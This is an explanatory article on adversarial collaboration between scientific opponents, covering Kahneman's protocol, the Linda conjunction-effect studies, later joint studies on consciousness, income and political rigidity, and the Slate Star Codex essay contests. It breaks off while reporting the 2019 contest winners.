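# Adversarial collaboration: joint research between opponents as a way to resolve disputes

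## What is an adversarial collaboration, and how did Kahneman's version work?

An adversarial collaboration is joint work by people with opposing views, under agreed rules, to test or assess a claim they disagree about. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, named the method, and in 2001 he and two colleagues published a protocol for it. Researchers have since used it in psychology, economics, the study of consciousness and forecasting about the risks of artificial intelligence. Most collaborations run an experiment, but a few produce only a joint text, such as the one Kahneman wrote in 2009 with Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies expert intuition. Supporters hope the method can settle disputes that would otherwise continue in print for decades.

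When scientists disagree, one normally publishes a critique, the target replies, and the critic publishes a rejoinder. Kahneman took part in many such exchanges and came to hate them. In a 2003 passage reprinted in American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals*, he complained that "hardly anyone ever admits an error". In a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, he said that critics usually caricature the opposing position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. He called this "angry science".

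In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together. Kahneman argued for this partly because he thought theorists' intuition steers them, usually without their noticing, toward experiments that will probably support their view. An adversary pushes for experiments that might count against it. Many teams add an arbiter, a neutral person whom both sides trust, who settles disputes about procedure and may collect and hold the data. Many now also preregister the study, which means that before anyone sees the data, they make a dated record of their predictions, their methods and how they will interpret each outcome.

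### The quarrel about Linda

The study that introduced the protocol grew out of a dispute over an experiment from the early 1980s, in which Kahneman and his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky showed people a description of an invented woman named Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked to rank statements about her by probability, 85% of people in the original study thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller, according to Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*.

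Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, the probability of "A and B" cannot exceed the probability of A. Psychologists call the mistake of judging otherwise the conjunction effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely someone is to belong to a category by how closely they resemble its typical member, and Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

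Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and persistent critic of this research, proposed in 1991 that such errors shrink or even disappear when people are asked for a frequency (how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers?) instead of a probability. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996, Gigerenzer answered, and the pair added a postscript. Collins traces this exchange in a blog post, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) accused his opponents of misstating his claim and relying on heuristics "that explain everything and nothing".

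Kahneman and Tversky's reply included an experiment with frequencies, in which people estimated the number of "bank tellers", the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", or both. Most people who estimated both numbers obeyed the rule. When separate groups each estimated one number, the average for "bank tellers and active feminists" was higher. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people still used the heuristic and overrode it only when they saw both categories side by side and noticed that one contained the other.

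Ralph Hertwig, a former student of Gigerenzer's, objected to the wording. "And" can mean either the overlap of two groups or the two groups combined. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party has invited both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. A reader who takes "bank tellers and active feminists" in this second sense, as a union, counts everyone in either group, so a higher number than for bank tellers alone is correct. In an unpublished 1997 study, Hertwig had asked students in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda. Their average estimates were 132 "bank tellers", 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who judged the phrase with "and", 30% spontaneously asked him which meaning he intended.

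At this point the two men agreed to work together, with Barbara Mellers, then at Ohio State University, as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) describe both positions in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Kahneman granted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that his participants had read it as a union. He accepted that "who are" would remove the effect, but thought this was only because the phrase so strongly prompts people to think of the overlap. Hertwig then offered a compromise, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is clumsy English but hard to read as a union. He predicted that the conjunction effect would disappear with "and are", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

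### Three experiments

Each participant read the sketch of Linda and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted one description. Different groups saw different descriptions, so nobody could compare "bank tellers" with "bank tellers and feminists". Participants did the same for James, a dropout from a bohemian family, for whom "artists" was the likely category and "Republicans" the unlikely one. The experiments differed in the number of filler items, which were other categories, such as high school teachers, that participants also had to estimate.

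| Mean estimate per 100 people | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Linda: "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| James: "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| James: "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

For Linda, the results of Experiment 1 favored Kahneman. "And are" produced as large an effect as "and", and "feminist bank tellers", which Kahneman had proposed because it contains no "and" to misread, produced a weaker one (32.3). But "bank tellers who are feminists" also produced an effect (34.6), though both men had predicted none. For James, no phrase produced an effect. Looking back, the three suspected that the filler items were responsible. They also noticed that James left less room for an effect, because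 participants had put artists only 12.1 points above Republicans, compared with 33.5 points for feminists over bank tellers.

Under their agreement, each man could now add one study. Hertwig asked for a version without fillers. In Experiment 2, as he had predicted, the effect remained with "and" and disappeared with "and are" for Linda, James and a third character, Bill. Kahneman suspected that people reason more carefully when they judge one description in isolation, and that comparing it with other categories brings back quick judgment by resemblance. For Experiment 3 he asked for five fillers, which participants had to rank by frequency before giving any numbers. The effect returned with both phrases and for both characters.

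The main finding is therefore the role of the fillers, which nobody had predicted. But it depends on comparisons between separate samples. Experiment 1 had about 108 Ohio State students per group, Experiment 2 had about 96, and Experiment 3, at Berkeley, had only about 40.

Both men accepted that fillers make people compare categories, and that comparison makes the conjunction effect more likely. One sign was that the effect appeared more often among participants whose answers for the target and the filler added up to 100, although nobody had told them that the numbers should. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect and mattered less in Experiments 1 and 3. Kahneman wrote that the result of Experiment 2 "came as a complete surprise to me", and conceded that the experiments had identified conditions in which people override the heuristic.

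Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the data differently. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but barely changed the estimate for "and are". He argued that an experimenter could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers, and that the ambiguity of "and" explained the results well when there were no fillers. Kahneman held that Experiments 1 and 3 had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity account. If participants did not read "and" as a union in those experiments, he saw no reason to think they did in Experiment 2. He thought that participants without a filler to distract them had noticed what "and are" implies. He admitted that he came up with this explanation after seeing the data, and he listed ways to test it, such as repeating Experiment 2 with participants under extra mental load.

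### The eight rules

Kahneman later recalled that the collaboration with Hertwig took a long time and was at times "quite unpleasant", because they both wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. He had already run a friendlier one, on regret, with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, and had drafted a protocol. Mellers and colleagues published a revised version in 2001, with rules that they thought would have improved their own experience. Most of the rules guard against specific ways such a project can fail.

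1. A scholar who feels tempted to write a critique, or to run a refutation alone, should consider proposing a joint study. If the theories or the laboratory routines are far apart, the adversaries should ask a trusted colleague to be the arbiter, so that a disagreement over procedure does not end the project.
2. The adversaries agree on the details of a first study and look for results that would change their minds at least a little. Each also states in advance how they would interpret an unwelcome result, and the arbiter writes this down. Otherwise they will argue later about who predicted what.
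3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication of those data. Neither side then has to take the other's results on trust.
4. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. The loser of a round nearly always finds a flaw in it afterward. This rule gives the objection an outlet, and the limit of one stops the series from running forever.
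5. They commit to a single article with all of them as authors. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, at a length fixed in advance and policed by the arbiter. Nobody has to sign a conclusion they reject, and nobody gets to bury the other in text.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one adversary if the other stops cooperating, provided that the report explains what happened. This takes away the loser's veto.
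7. They work quickly, to deadlines set in advance, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that demands for major revisions may be impossible to meet. The text is a negotiated settlement, and a rewrite would reopen the negotiation.

Kahneman later singled out the fourth rule as the key to the protocol. He thought that people who go back on an agreed test usually do so in good faith. Before the result is known, a theorist has trouble imagining how their theory could accommodate an outcome it seems to rule out. Afterward, they can much more easily work backward from the result to a slightly amended theory. A written prediction lets readers see which explanations came before the data and which came after, although it cannot prevent such amendments. Preregistration now does the same publicly, and Kahneman thought it particularly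 useful to combine it with adversarial collaboration.

The rules do not require the adversaries to end in agreement. Mellers and colleagues opened their article by saying that they had disagreed at the start and still did. They proposed judging a collaboration by whether it yields "surprising results, insightful discussions, and testable hypotheses", and theirs succeeded by that standard. The standard is lenient, and they proposed it knowing how their own collaboration had turned out. But it does fit later experience, since Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) found in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that participants rarely abandon their original theory.

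### The 1988 precedent

The 2001 article presented the method as new. Four months later the journal printed a correction, *Erratum*, in which Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) reported that the psychologist Edwin Locke had told them the method was good but not new. Latham, Erez and Locke had published a similar collaboration in 1988, and the correction included an apology to all three.

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez studied goals at work. Erez had found that people commit more strongly to a goal, and perform better, when they have helped to set it. Latham had found that assigned goals work about as well. With Edwin Locke as mediator, each went through the other's studies, and together they listed every difference in procedure that might explain the conflict. According to SIOP's *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the professional society for industrial psychology, some of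 these differences did not appear in the published articles. Latham's experimenters had thanked people, told them who wanted the work done and assured them that the goal was difficult but attainable. Erez's had told them what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

The pair designed four experiments, run at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland, and found that the wording was the main cause. A goal that the experimenter explained and "sold" worked as well as one that people had helped to set, but a curt order did not. Four other procedural details contributed less, including the difficulty of the goal and whether people had already chosen a goal of their own. Each of the three added a commentary, and some disagreement remained, but they had largely explained why their findings conflicted. Their dispute was easier to resolve than the one about Linda because it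 came down to what experimenters said to people, which the next experiment could vary, whereas Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about what goes on in a reader's mind.

### Later tests of the ambiguity account

Kahneman had suggested in 2001 using a Venn diagram to ask participants how they read "and". Hertwig, Benz and Krauss did so seven years later, in Berlin and without fillers. Of 59 people who judged "bank tellers and active feminists", 14 shaded the union of the two circles and gave an average estimate of 59.1 out of 100. The other 45 shaded the overlap and averaged 10.2, which did not differ significantly from the 7.1 that a separate group gave for bank tellers alone. So the minority who read the phrase as a union had produced the whole effect. By 2011 the debate had returned to the old format of article and reply, and that year Tentori and Crupi used the same check in two new experiments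 and reported contradictory results in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered close replication of the 2001 study with 1,032 people recruited online. They left out the fillers, as Hertwig had in Experiment 2. For Linda, the average estimates were 9.9 bank tellers, 18.8 with "and" and 19.6 with "and are". Both phrases produced a conjunction effect of about half a standard deviation, with no meaningful difference between them. There was no effect for James, where the average estimates were 18.4 Republicans, 15.2 with "and" and 15.6 with "and are". The team suspected that James does not resemble an artist as closely as Linda resembles a feminist. The estimates of 36 artists for James and 58 feminists for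 Linda fit that idea.

Chandrashekar and colleagues concluded that their Linda results support Kahneman and give no support to the ambiguity account. Their evidence against ambiguity is indirect, because they compared two phrases and did not ask participants how they had read them. The results also fit Kahneman's original prediction better than the explanation he devised when that prediction seemed to fail in Experiment 2. His explanation was that people who judge a single description without fillers notice what "and are" implies, but people in the replication judged a single description without fillers and still showed the effect.

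## Do joint experiments change the minds of the scientists who run them?

Two decades after Kahneman and his colleagues published their protocol, adversarial collaborations were still rare. The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania to make them more common. In making their case, they cite the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because anyone convinces them. In slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022), Clark cited research showing that scientists' prior beliefs and politics affect how they judge studies, including their own, and that scholars bend methods and analyses toward the conclusions they prefer.

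Academic incentives add to the problem, according to American Scientist. Journals reward novelty, which often means contradicting earlier work. Two camps can each publish supporting evidence for decades while rarely addressing the other's. Preregistration alone does not prevent this, because a team of like-minded researchers can preregister a test that happens to suit their theory. Clark and Tetlock want an adversary involved when the team chooses the test.

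The Adversarial Collaboration Project helps opponents design joint studies, on subjects such as implicit bias and political bias in psychology. It also works with a few journals and gives awards. In 2023 it chose two early-career researchers, Maximilian Primbs and Paul Connor, who planned to test a disputed model of implicit bias together.

At least one dispute largely ended after a joint study. Kahneman had reported in 2010 that happiness rises with income only up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth of the University of Pennsylvania found that it keeps rising. The two then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported in 2023 that happiness does level off, but only among the least happy 20% of people. They traced the conflict to standard assumptions in their earlier analyses. Each had been right about part of the population, so neither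 had to accept that he was entirely wrong.

### Agreement on the numbers

A study of political ideology shows how adversaries can agree on every number and still disagree about who was right. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, tested three views: that conservatives cling to their beliefs most, that people at both political extremes do, and that neither side does so more than the other. The team included researchers who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity but could all accept only one, how far people change their minds when they see evidence. They then pretested political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. An arbiter who had not published in support of any of the three views analyzed the data.

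In two preregistered studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of statements such as "State economies perform better under Republican governors than under Democratic governors", saw evidence for them and rated them again. Conservatives and people with extreme views updated slightly less. On a scale from −100 to 100, people updated about one point less for each standard deviation of self-described conservatism, and 1.0 to 1.5 points less for each standard deviation of extremism.

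All the adversaries accepted these figures. They also agreed that moderates were the least rigid and that the effects were too small to be of much practical use. But they acknowledged that believers in conservative rigidity could take a small, fairly consistent effect as support, while believers in symmetry could take an effect close to zero as support for their own view. Both interpretations remained open because the team had deliberately not set a minimum effect size that would count. Any cutoff seemed arbitrary, and they wanted to weigh the results together. The 2001 protocol asked each adversary to say in advance what an unwelcome result would mean, but a result near zero would be unwelcome to believers in conservative rigidity only if they had named a threshold.

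### What participants report

Clark, Tetlock and Calvin Isch also asked 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations how they had found the experience. Twenty-nine people from 13 of the projects replied, including three who had been arbiters. About 34% said they had updated their beliefs, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said that both theories had evolved, or that they now knew when each side's intuition held. One rejected the question, arguing that scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science".

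Isch and colleagues asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so the 34% may include scientists who saw their opponent move but did not change their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the adversary had moved closer to them. Five thought the adversary had not moved far enough. Nobody said that the results favored the opponent more. Both sides of a dispute cannot have won it, so if this pattern held across complete pairs of adversaries, some of them must have judged the results too favorably to their own side. The survey is not enough to establish this, because people whose side did well may have been more willing to reply.

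Twenty-seven of the 29 participants would nevertheless do another joint study, although nine of them would be choosy about the partner or the question. Most thought the joint study was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. They described long negotiations over methods but few personal conflicts. One said the article-and-reply format had been "much more confrontational" and less satisfying.

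These answers come from people who had finished or nearly finished a project. Nobody who had abandoned one replied, so the survey provides little evidence about how often such projects collapse or how bad the worst ones are. The researchers also relied on people's recollections, in some cases perhaps many years later, since they asked about projects going back to 1988. People who gradually change their minds can forget what they used to think, and people who enjoyed a project may remember it as more enlightening than it was. Isch and colleagues suggest asking scientists for their beliefs before and after the experiment, which would avoid both memory problems.

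Even a perfect measure of belief would need a standard for how much people should have changed their minds. One participant reported that nobody changed their mind because the results were not statistically significant in either direction, which may have been the right response. An arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought that no result so far had called for it, because both sides had usually exaggerated. Replication Index's blog post *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) criticizes these projects for not overcoming bias and tending to agree only that "more research is needed". This criticism fits the study of rigidity fairly well but fits the income study poorly, since the income study ended with a specific answer.

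### Kahneman's 15 IQ points

Kahneman came to expect that no experiment would do much to change a scientist's mind. In his lecture on the method, he traced this to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in an apparent-motion effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her view within minutes. When she designed a test of his theory and he lost, he did the same. He joked that an unwelcome result raises a theorist's IQ by 15 points. They took eight more years to publish the experiments.

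Kahneman thought that clever excuses were only part of the problem. He argued that we usually accept the reasons for a belief because we already hold it, even though we think the reasons came first, so refuting them changes little. He offered himself as an example. In his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he had relied on studies of behavioral priming, such as one in which people who had been made to think of old age walked more slowly. After other researchers largely discredited those studies, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not name any important opinion about the mind that he had changed as a result.

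These are one man's recollections, and he chose them to make a point, but they suggest a useful distinction between believing a finding and believing a theory. Kahneman stopped believing the priming results but kept his general view of the mind. If a survey asks scientists only whether they changed their minds, the answers won't show which kind of belief changed.

Kahneman did not think that changed minds were the main benefit of joint experiments. His first three had all produced messy results, in which both sides had made wrong predictions. This disappointed him at first, but he later thought it might be the best outcome available, because exposing weaknesses in both theories is useful even if nobody concedes. He borrowed a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished between theories that improve in response to surprising results and theories that only gain new defenses.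 Kahneman thought that everyone eventually sees which kind a theory is, "except perhaps the theorist".

### Rivals who kept working together

A single experiment gives theorists only one chance to adjust, but in *How Do Scientific Views Change*, Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) describe a collaboration that lasted several years. Three laboratories in different countries had rival theories of working memory, the small amount of information that people keep in mind while they think or act. Robert Logie of the University of Edinburgh sees working memory as a set of specialized components, including separate stores for words and for images. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* explains that Nelson Cowan of the University of Missouri treats it as an activated part of long-term memory and does not assume such separate stores.

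The laboratories asked younger and older adults to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Tasks like these bear on the dispute because two activities should interfere with each other more if they share a mental system than if they use different ones. The teams preregistered their predictions and ran every study in two laboratories at once, which made it hard for anyone to blame a bad result on the other side's procedures.

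Cowan and colleagues concluded that senior researchers will not usually abandon their own theory for an opponent's. They argued that the theories still become more alike, because each must account for the same growing body of evidence, and nobody can dismiss evidence they helped to produce. This is a smaller change than switching theories, but it could matter more over a decade, since a theorist can keep a theory's name while replacing much of its content. However, Cowan and colleagues based this argument on their own experience. Showing that the collaboration caused the convergence would require comparing them with rivals who followed the same literature without working together.

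*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (Logie, 2023) gives another reason why conversion may be the wrong thing to look for. People use different strategies for the same memory task, so two theories may each describe some of the participants, though averaging the results can hide this. Rival theories may also address different levels of explanation. In such cases an experiment can show each side where its theory applies, and it would be an overreaction for a scientist to concede total defeat.

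### Two theories of consciousness

The largest test so far compared two theories of consciousness that had each gathered support for years without being tested directly against each other. Integrated information theory (IIT) equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of information when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part in this process.

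The Cogitate consortium brought together supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither. The supporters helped choose the predictions and agreed in advance on what would count as a pass or a failure, but neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams recorded the participants' brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors outside the head or, in 34 patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

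The consortium preregistered predictions on three questions.

| Question | IIT predicted | GNWT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back of the brain, with nothing to gain from adding prefrontal signals | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but the prefrontal cortex mostly did not distinguish orientations |
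| How does the brain maintain an experience? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | A short prefrontal burst when an image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back tracked the image's duration, but the second prefrontal burst was generally missing |
| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, with one another, throughout the experience | Specialized visual areas with the prefrontal cortex | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and early visual areas |

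IIT therefore failed on the third question, which was serious because, according to the theory, connections within a network determine the experience. The researchers also did not find the second burst that GNWT's supporters needed to explain how the brain registers that an image has gone. The first question was a problem for GNWT too, because a person looking at a face sees which way it is turned, but the prefrontal cortex carried little information about that.

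Each camp could also find support in the data. Using recordings from electrodes inside the skull, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from activity at the back of the brain, for roughly as long as the image lasted, which fits IIT. It could do so with about 70% accuracy from prefrontal activity, for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, which fits GNWT's idea of a short burst. But IIT's success counted for less, because the consortium had agreed beforehand that this prediction was not critical for the theory, which concerns what information does within a network and not how much an outside observer can read from it.

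Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that adversaries agree beforehand to "be willing to change their minds" if the results go against them. Kahneman, who knew of the Templeton-funded consciousness projects while they were under way, warned against expecting even successful collaborations to change many minds. He predicted that the theorists would go back on their commitment. In June 2025, two months after the results appeared in *Nature*, Isch and colleagues wrote that they knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

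### How much of a theory can one experiment reach?

A theorist can honestly keep the core of either theory and revise the claims that Cogitate tested. The core is an abstract idea, integrated information for IIT and the global workspace for GNWT, and the tested claims were about where in the brain to find it. A supporter of IIT could decide that its predictions had the wrong brain areas or the wrong kind of synchrony, and a supporter of GNWT could give the prefrontal cortex a smaller role. Some of the predictions also follow from other theories that involve the same brain areas, so even a clear success would not single out one theory.

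Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged all of this. They answered that scientists cannot easily test either theory's core directly, whereas current methods can test the claims about the brain, and that anyone who studies proposed neural mechanisms faces the same difficulty. They expected the results to help other researchers judge the theories better. They also used clearly visible images, large samples and three recording methods so that nobody could easily blame a failed prediction on a weak signal.

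The answer is reasonable, but it lowers what a joint experiment can be expected to achieve. Such a test can make one version of a theory less believable and oblige its supporters to say which part they will revise, but it cannot force them to give up the core. It will become clear whether their revisions are improvements or excuses only if the revised theories make new predictions that later experiments can check. American Scientist argues similarly that in the social sciences no single study can conclusively refute a theory, and that the judgment of the wider research community matters more than whether the adversaries concede.

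### A dispute in which confidence converged

In June 2026, two camps of psychologists came closer together. They had been arguing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about minority salience, the tendency to overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a display. They disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the minority in the display is also a minority in their own community. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used large language models to extract the competing claims, identify the central disagreements and draft experiments. The researchers then refined the designs and preregistered two experiments.

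The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities. This let the researchers separate the effect of seeing a particular group from the effect of that group being a local minority. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

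Several features probably made this easier than in the consciousness project. The question was narrow, and the experiments could answer it without a long chain of assumptions linking a general theory to a measurement. The result also had a clear direction, unlike the tiny effects in the study of political rigidity. The researchers tracked confidence in specific hypotheses, which a scientist can revise without giving up a broader theory, much as Kahneman did when he gave up the priming studies. The 1988 dispute about goal setting was similarly concrete and also ended mostly in agreement.

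The language models' contribution is less clear. Mellers and colleagues suggest that such a tool can help opponents start working together and make them more confident that the process is fair. But they did not compare their method with an adversarial collaboration run without AI, or with any other way of settling a dispute. They also had no comparison group of scientists who held the same opposing views and only read the results, so two clear experiments by outsiders might have brought the camps just as close.

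## Can opponents settle a dispute by writing together, without new data?

Kahneman twice worked with opponents on a text instead of an experiment. The first time, two people he considered friends had written an aggressive comment on one of his papers, and they turned down his offer of an adversarial collaboration. One of them thought a controversy would be more interesting. The day before his snide reply was due, Kahneman suggested replacing both pieces with a joint article, which listed what they agreed on and then gave their conflicting views topic by topic. They ended on civil terms. He later attempted something harder with Gary Klein, a joint answer to when to trust an expert's intuition.

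### When intuition deserves trust

Klein led a community of applied psychologists who admired expert intuition and mostly rejected Kahneman's work. He and Kahneman began collaborating in 2004 and worked together for about six years, despite objections from colleagues on both sides. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein trace their disagreement to what each had seen early in his career.

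In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict their performance, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Even after learning this, he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He had also read the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies, in which simple statistical formulas nearly always predicted people's behavior better than clinicians did. In the 1980s Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews. He expected them to choose between two options, but they usually thought of only one, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. Their years of experience made that first option a good one.

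Both men followed the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon in defining intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings to mind stored information that contains the answer. Intuition therefore requires a situation that offers reliable cues and a person who has had a chance to learn them.

The first condition is therefore a regular environment. A burning building probably shows signs of weakness before it collapses. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The stock market has no such cues for someone picking individual stocks, because the price would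 already reflect any useful public information. Long-term political forecasting also lacks such cues, and Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where skilled players lose some hands but make better bets.

The second condition is enough practice, with quick and clear feedback. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice. Experienced firefighters have seen many fires, but perhaps never one in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, so their intuition may fail there. Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. Because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them, which made his predictions come true.

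Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Many professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A financial analyst may be good at judging a company's commercial prospects but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

### Different experts in mind

Klein and Kahneman had largely been thinking about different people. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses, and he thought of engineers and weather forecasters as people who know the limits of their competence. Kahneman had in mind psychotherapists, intelligence analysts and finance professionals, who learn about their long-term mistakes late or never. According to the LitCharts study guide to Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he and Klein came to see this difference as the source of their disagreements.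 They could therefore get so far without an experiment, because the existing evidence on both sides did not conflict and they only had to work out where each body of evidence applied.

But they still disagreed about cases in between, such as a company deciding whether to buy a rival. In a joint interview, McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*, Klein said that such decisions have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuition, as long as they examine it before acting. Kahneman trusted intuition less when a problem was nearly unique. He wanted checklists most in irregular environments, to restrain overconfidence. Klein thought they helped less there, because it takes expertise to judge whether a condition on the list has been met. The 2009 paper does not specify how regular an environment has to be, so both men could accept its conditions and still give an executive different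 advice. Someone would have to test whether checklists improve such decisions, because more writing will not settle it.

Kahneman and Klein differed in attitude even where they accepted the same figures. In a review of 136 studies comparing formulas with human judgment, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas did better in 63, people in 8, and neither in 65. Both men attributed this advantage to the consistency of formulas when cues are weak. But when staff resisted adopting a formula, Kahneman usually saw the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the formula's value.

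The paper's subtitle is *A Failure to Disagree*. In *Conversations With Kahneman*, written after Kahneman's death in 2024, Klein called it "somewhat misleading because we disagreed all the time". He recalled that they tried at first to persuade each other but soon gave up. Kahneman said in his lecture that "we did not really agree", and that he had remained a critic of expert intuition while Klein remained an admirer. They had no arbiter and recorded no predictions, so nobody can measure how far either man's views changed. They also acknowledged that earlier researchers had anticipated many of their conclusions. The paper carries weight mainly because a leading figure from each camp signed it.

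### The Slate Star Codex contests

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried the same format with amateurs. In *Call For Adversarial Collaborations* (April 2018), he invited readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to find someone who disagreed with them and write a joint review of the evidence. He compared the result to a trial where the jury hears both sides, and he expected opponents to catch each other's errors. He strongly recommended a single factual question, such as whether gun control saves lives. The pair had to present a shared view, agreeing on how to describe each study and reaching a joint conclusion, even if it was only that the evidence was too weak to decide. Unlike Kahneman's protocol, Alexander's rules did not let adversaries who still disagreed write separate discussions.

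He had promised $1,000 to the best team but gave prizes to four, as he explained in *Adversarial Collaboration Contest Results*. An essay on whether schools serve advanced students adequately won $1,000 and the popular vote. One on whether transgender children should transition won $500, and two others, on mandatory childhood vaccination and on whether Islam is compatible with liberal democracy, won $250 each.

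Alexander asked the winners how far they had moved, and concluded that almost nobody had changed their mind on the main question but almost everyone had become more moderate. The education pair compared their experience to Kahneman's with Klein. One of them, writing as TracingWoodgrains, had assumed that most gifted pupils were miserable at school, and was surprised that most studies found them happier there than other pupils. His partner, a teacher, began to think more about students who find a class too easy. The two rarely disagreed about what a study showed, but they did disagree about how much it mattered, and they still disagreed deeply about education at the end.

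The vaccination essay shows that a joint conclusion can hide continuing disagreement. It rejected the idea that vaccines cause autoimmune disease, and Alexander was excited because he thought someone had changed their mind on a controversial topic. Then he learned that the vaccine skeptic, Mark Davis, still held his view. Davis had only accepted that the burden of proof was on him and that he had not convinced his partner, Mark W. Mark W stopped supporting mandatory vaccination because some countries reach high vaccination rates without it, and the two had agreed in advance that this would count against his position. Alexander worried that they had traded concessions. Mark W recommended that future teams state what would make them concede and include an impartial third person, both of which were already part of Kahneman's protocol.

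Alexander also suspected that the pair who wrote about Islam had avoided their cruxes, the questions whose answers would have changed their views. They described the institutions of six Muslim countries, found that Tunisia looked much like a liberal democracy, and concluded that Islam and liberal democracy were compatible. Alexander thought most people who ask whether they are compatible want to know whether Islam makes democracy less likely.

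### Factual and moral questions

The second contest drew eight essays, and Alexander announced the results in January 2020 in *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Winners*. Adrian Liberman and Calvin Reese won with 26.9% of the vote for an essay on whether calorie restriction slows aging. David G and Froolow came second with 26.2% for an essay on whether eating meat is a net harm. Because the vote was so close, Alexander gave the winners $1,300 and the runners-up $1,200.

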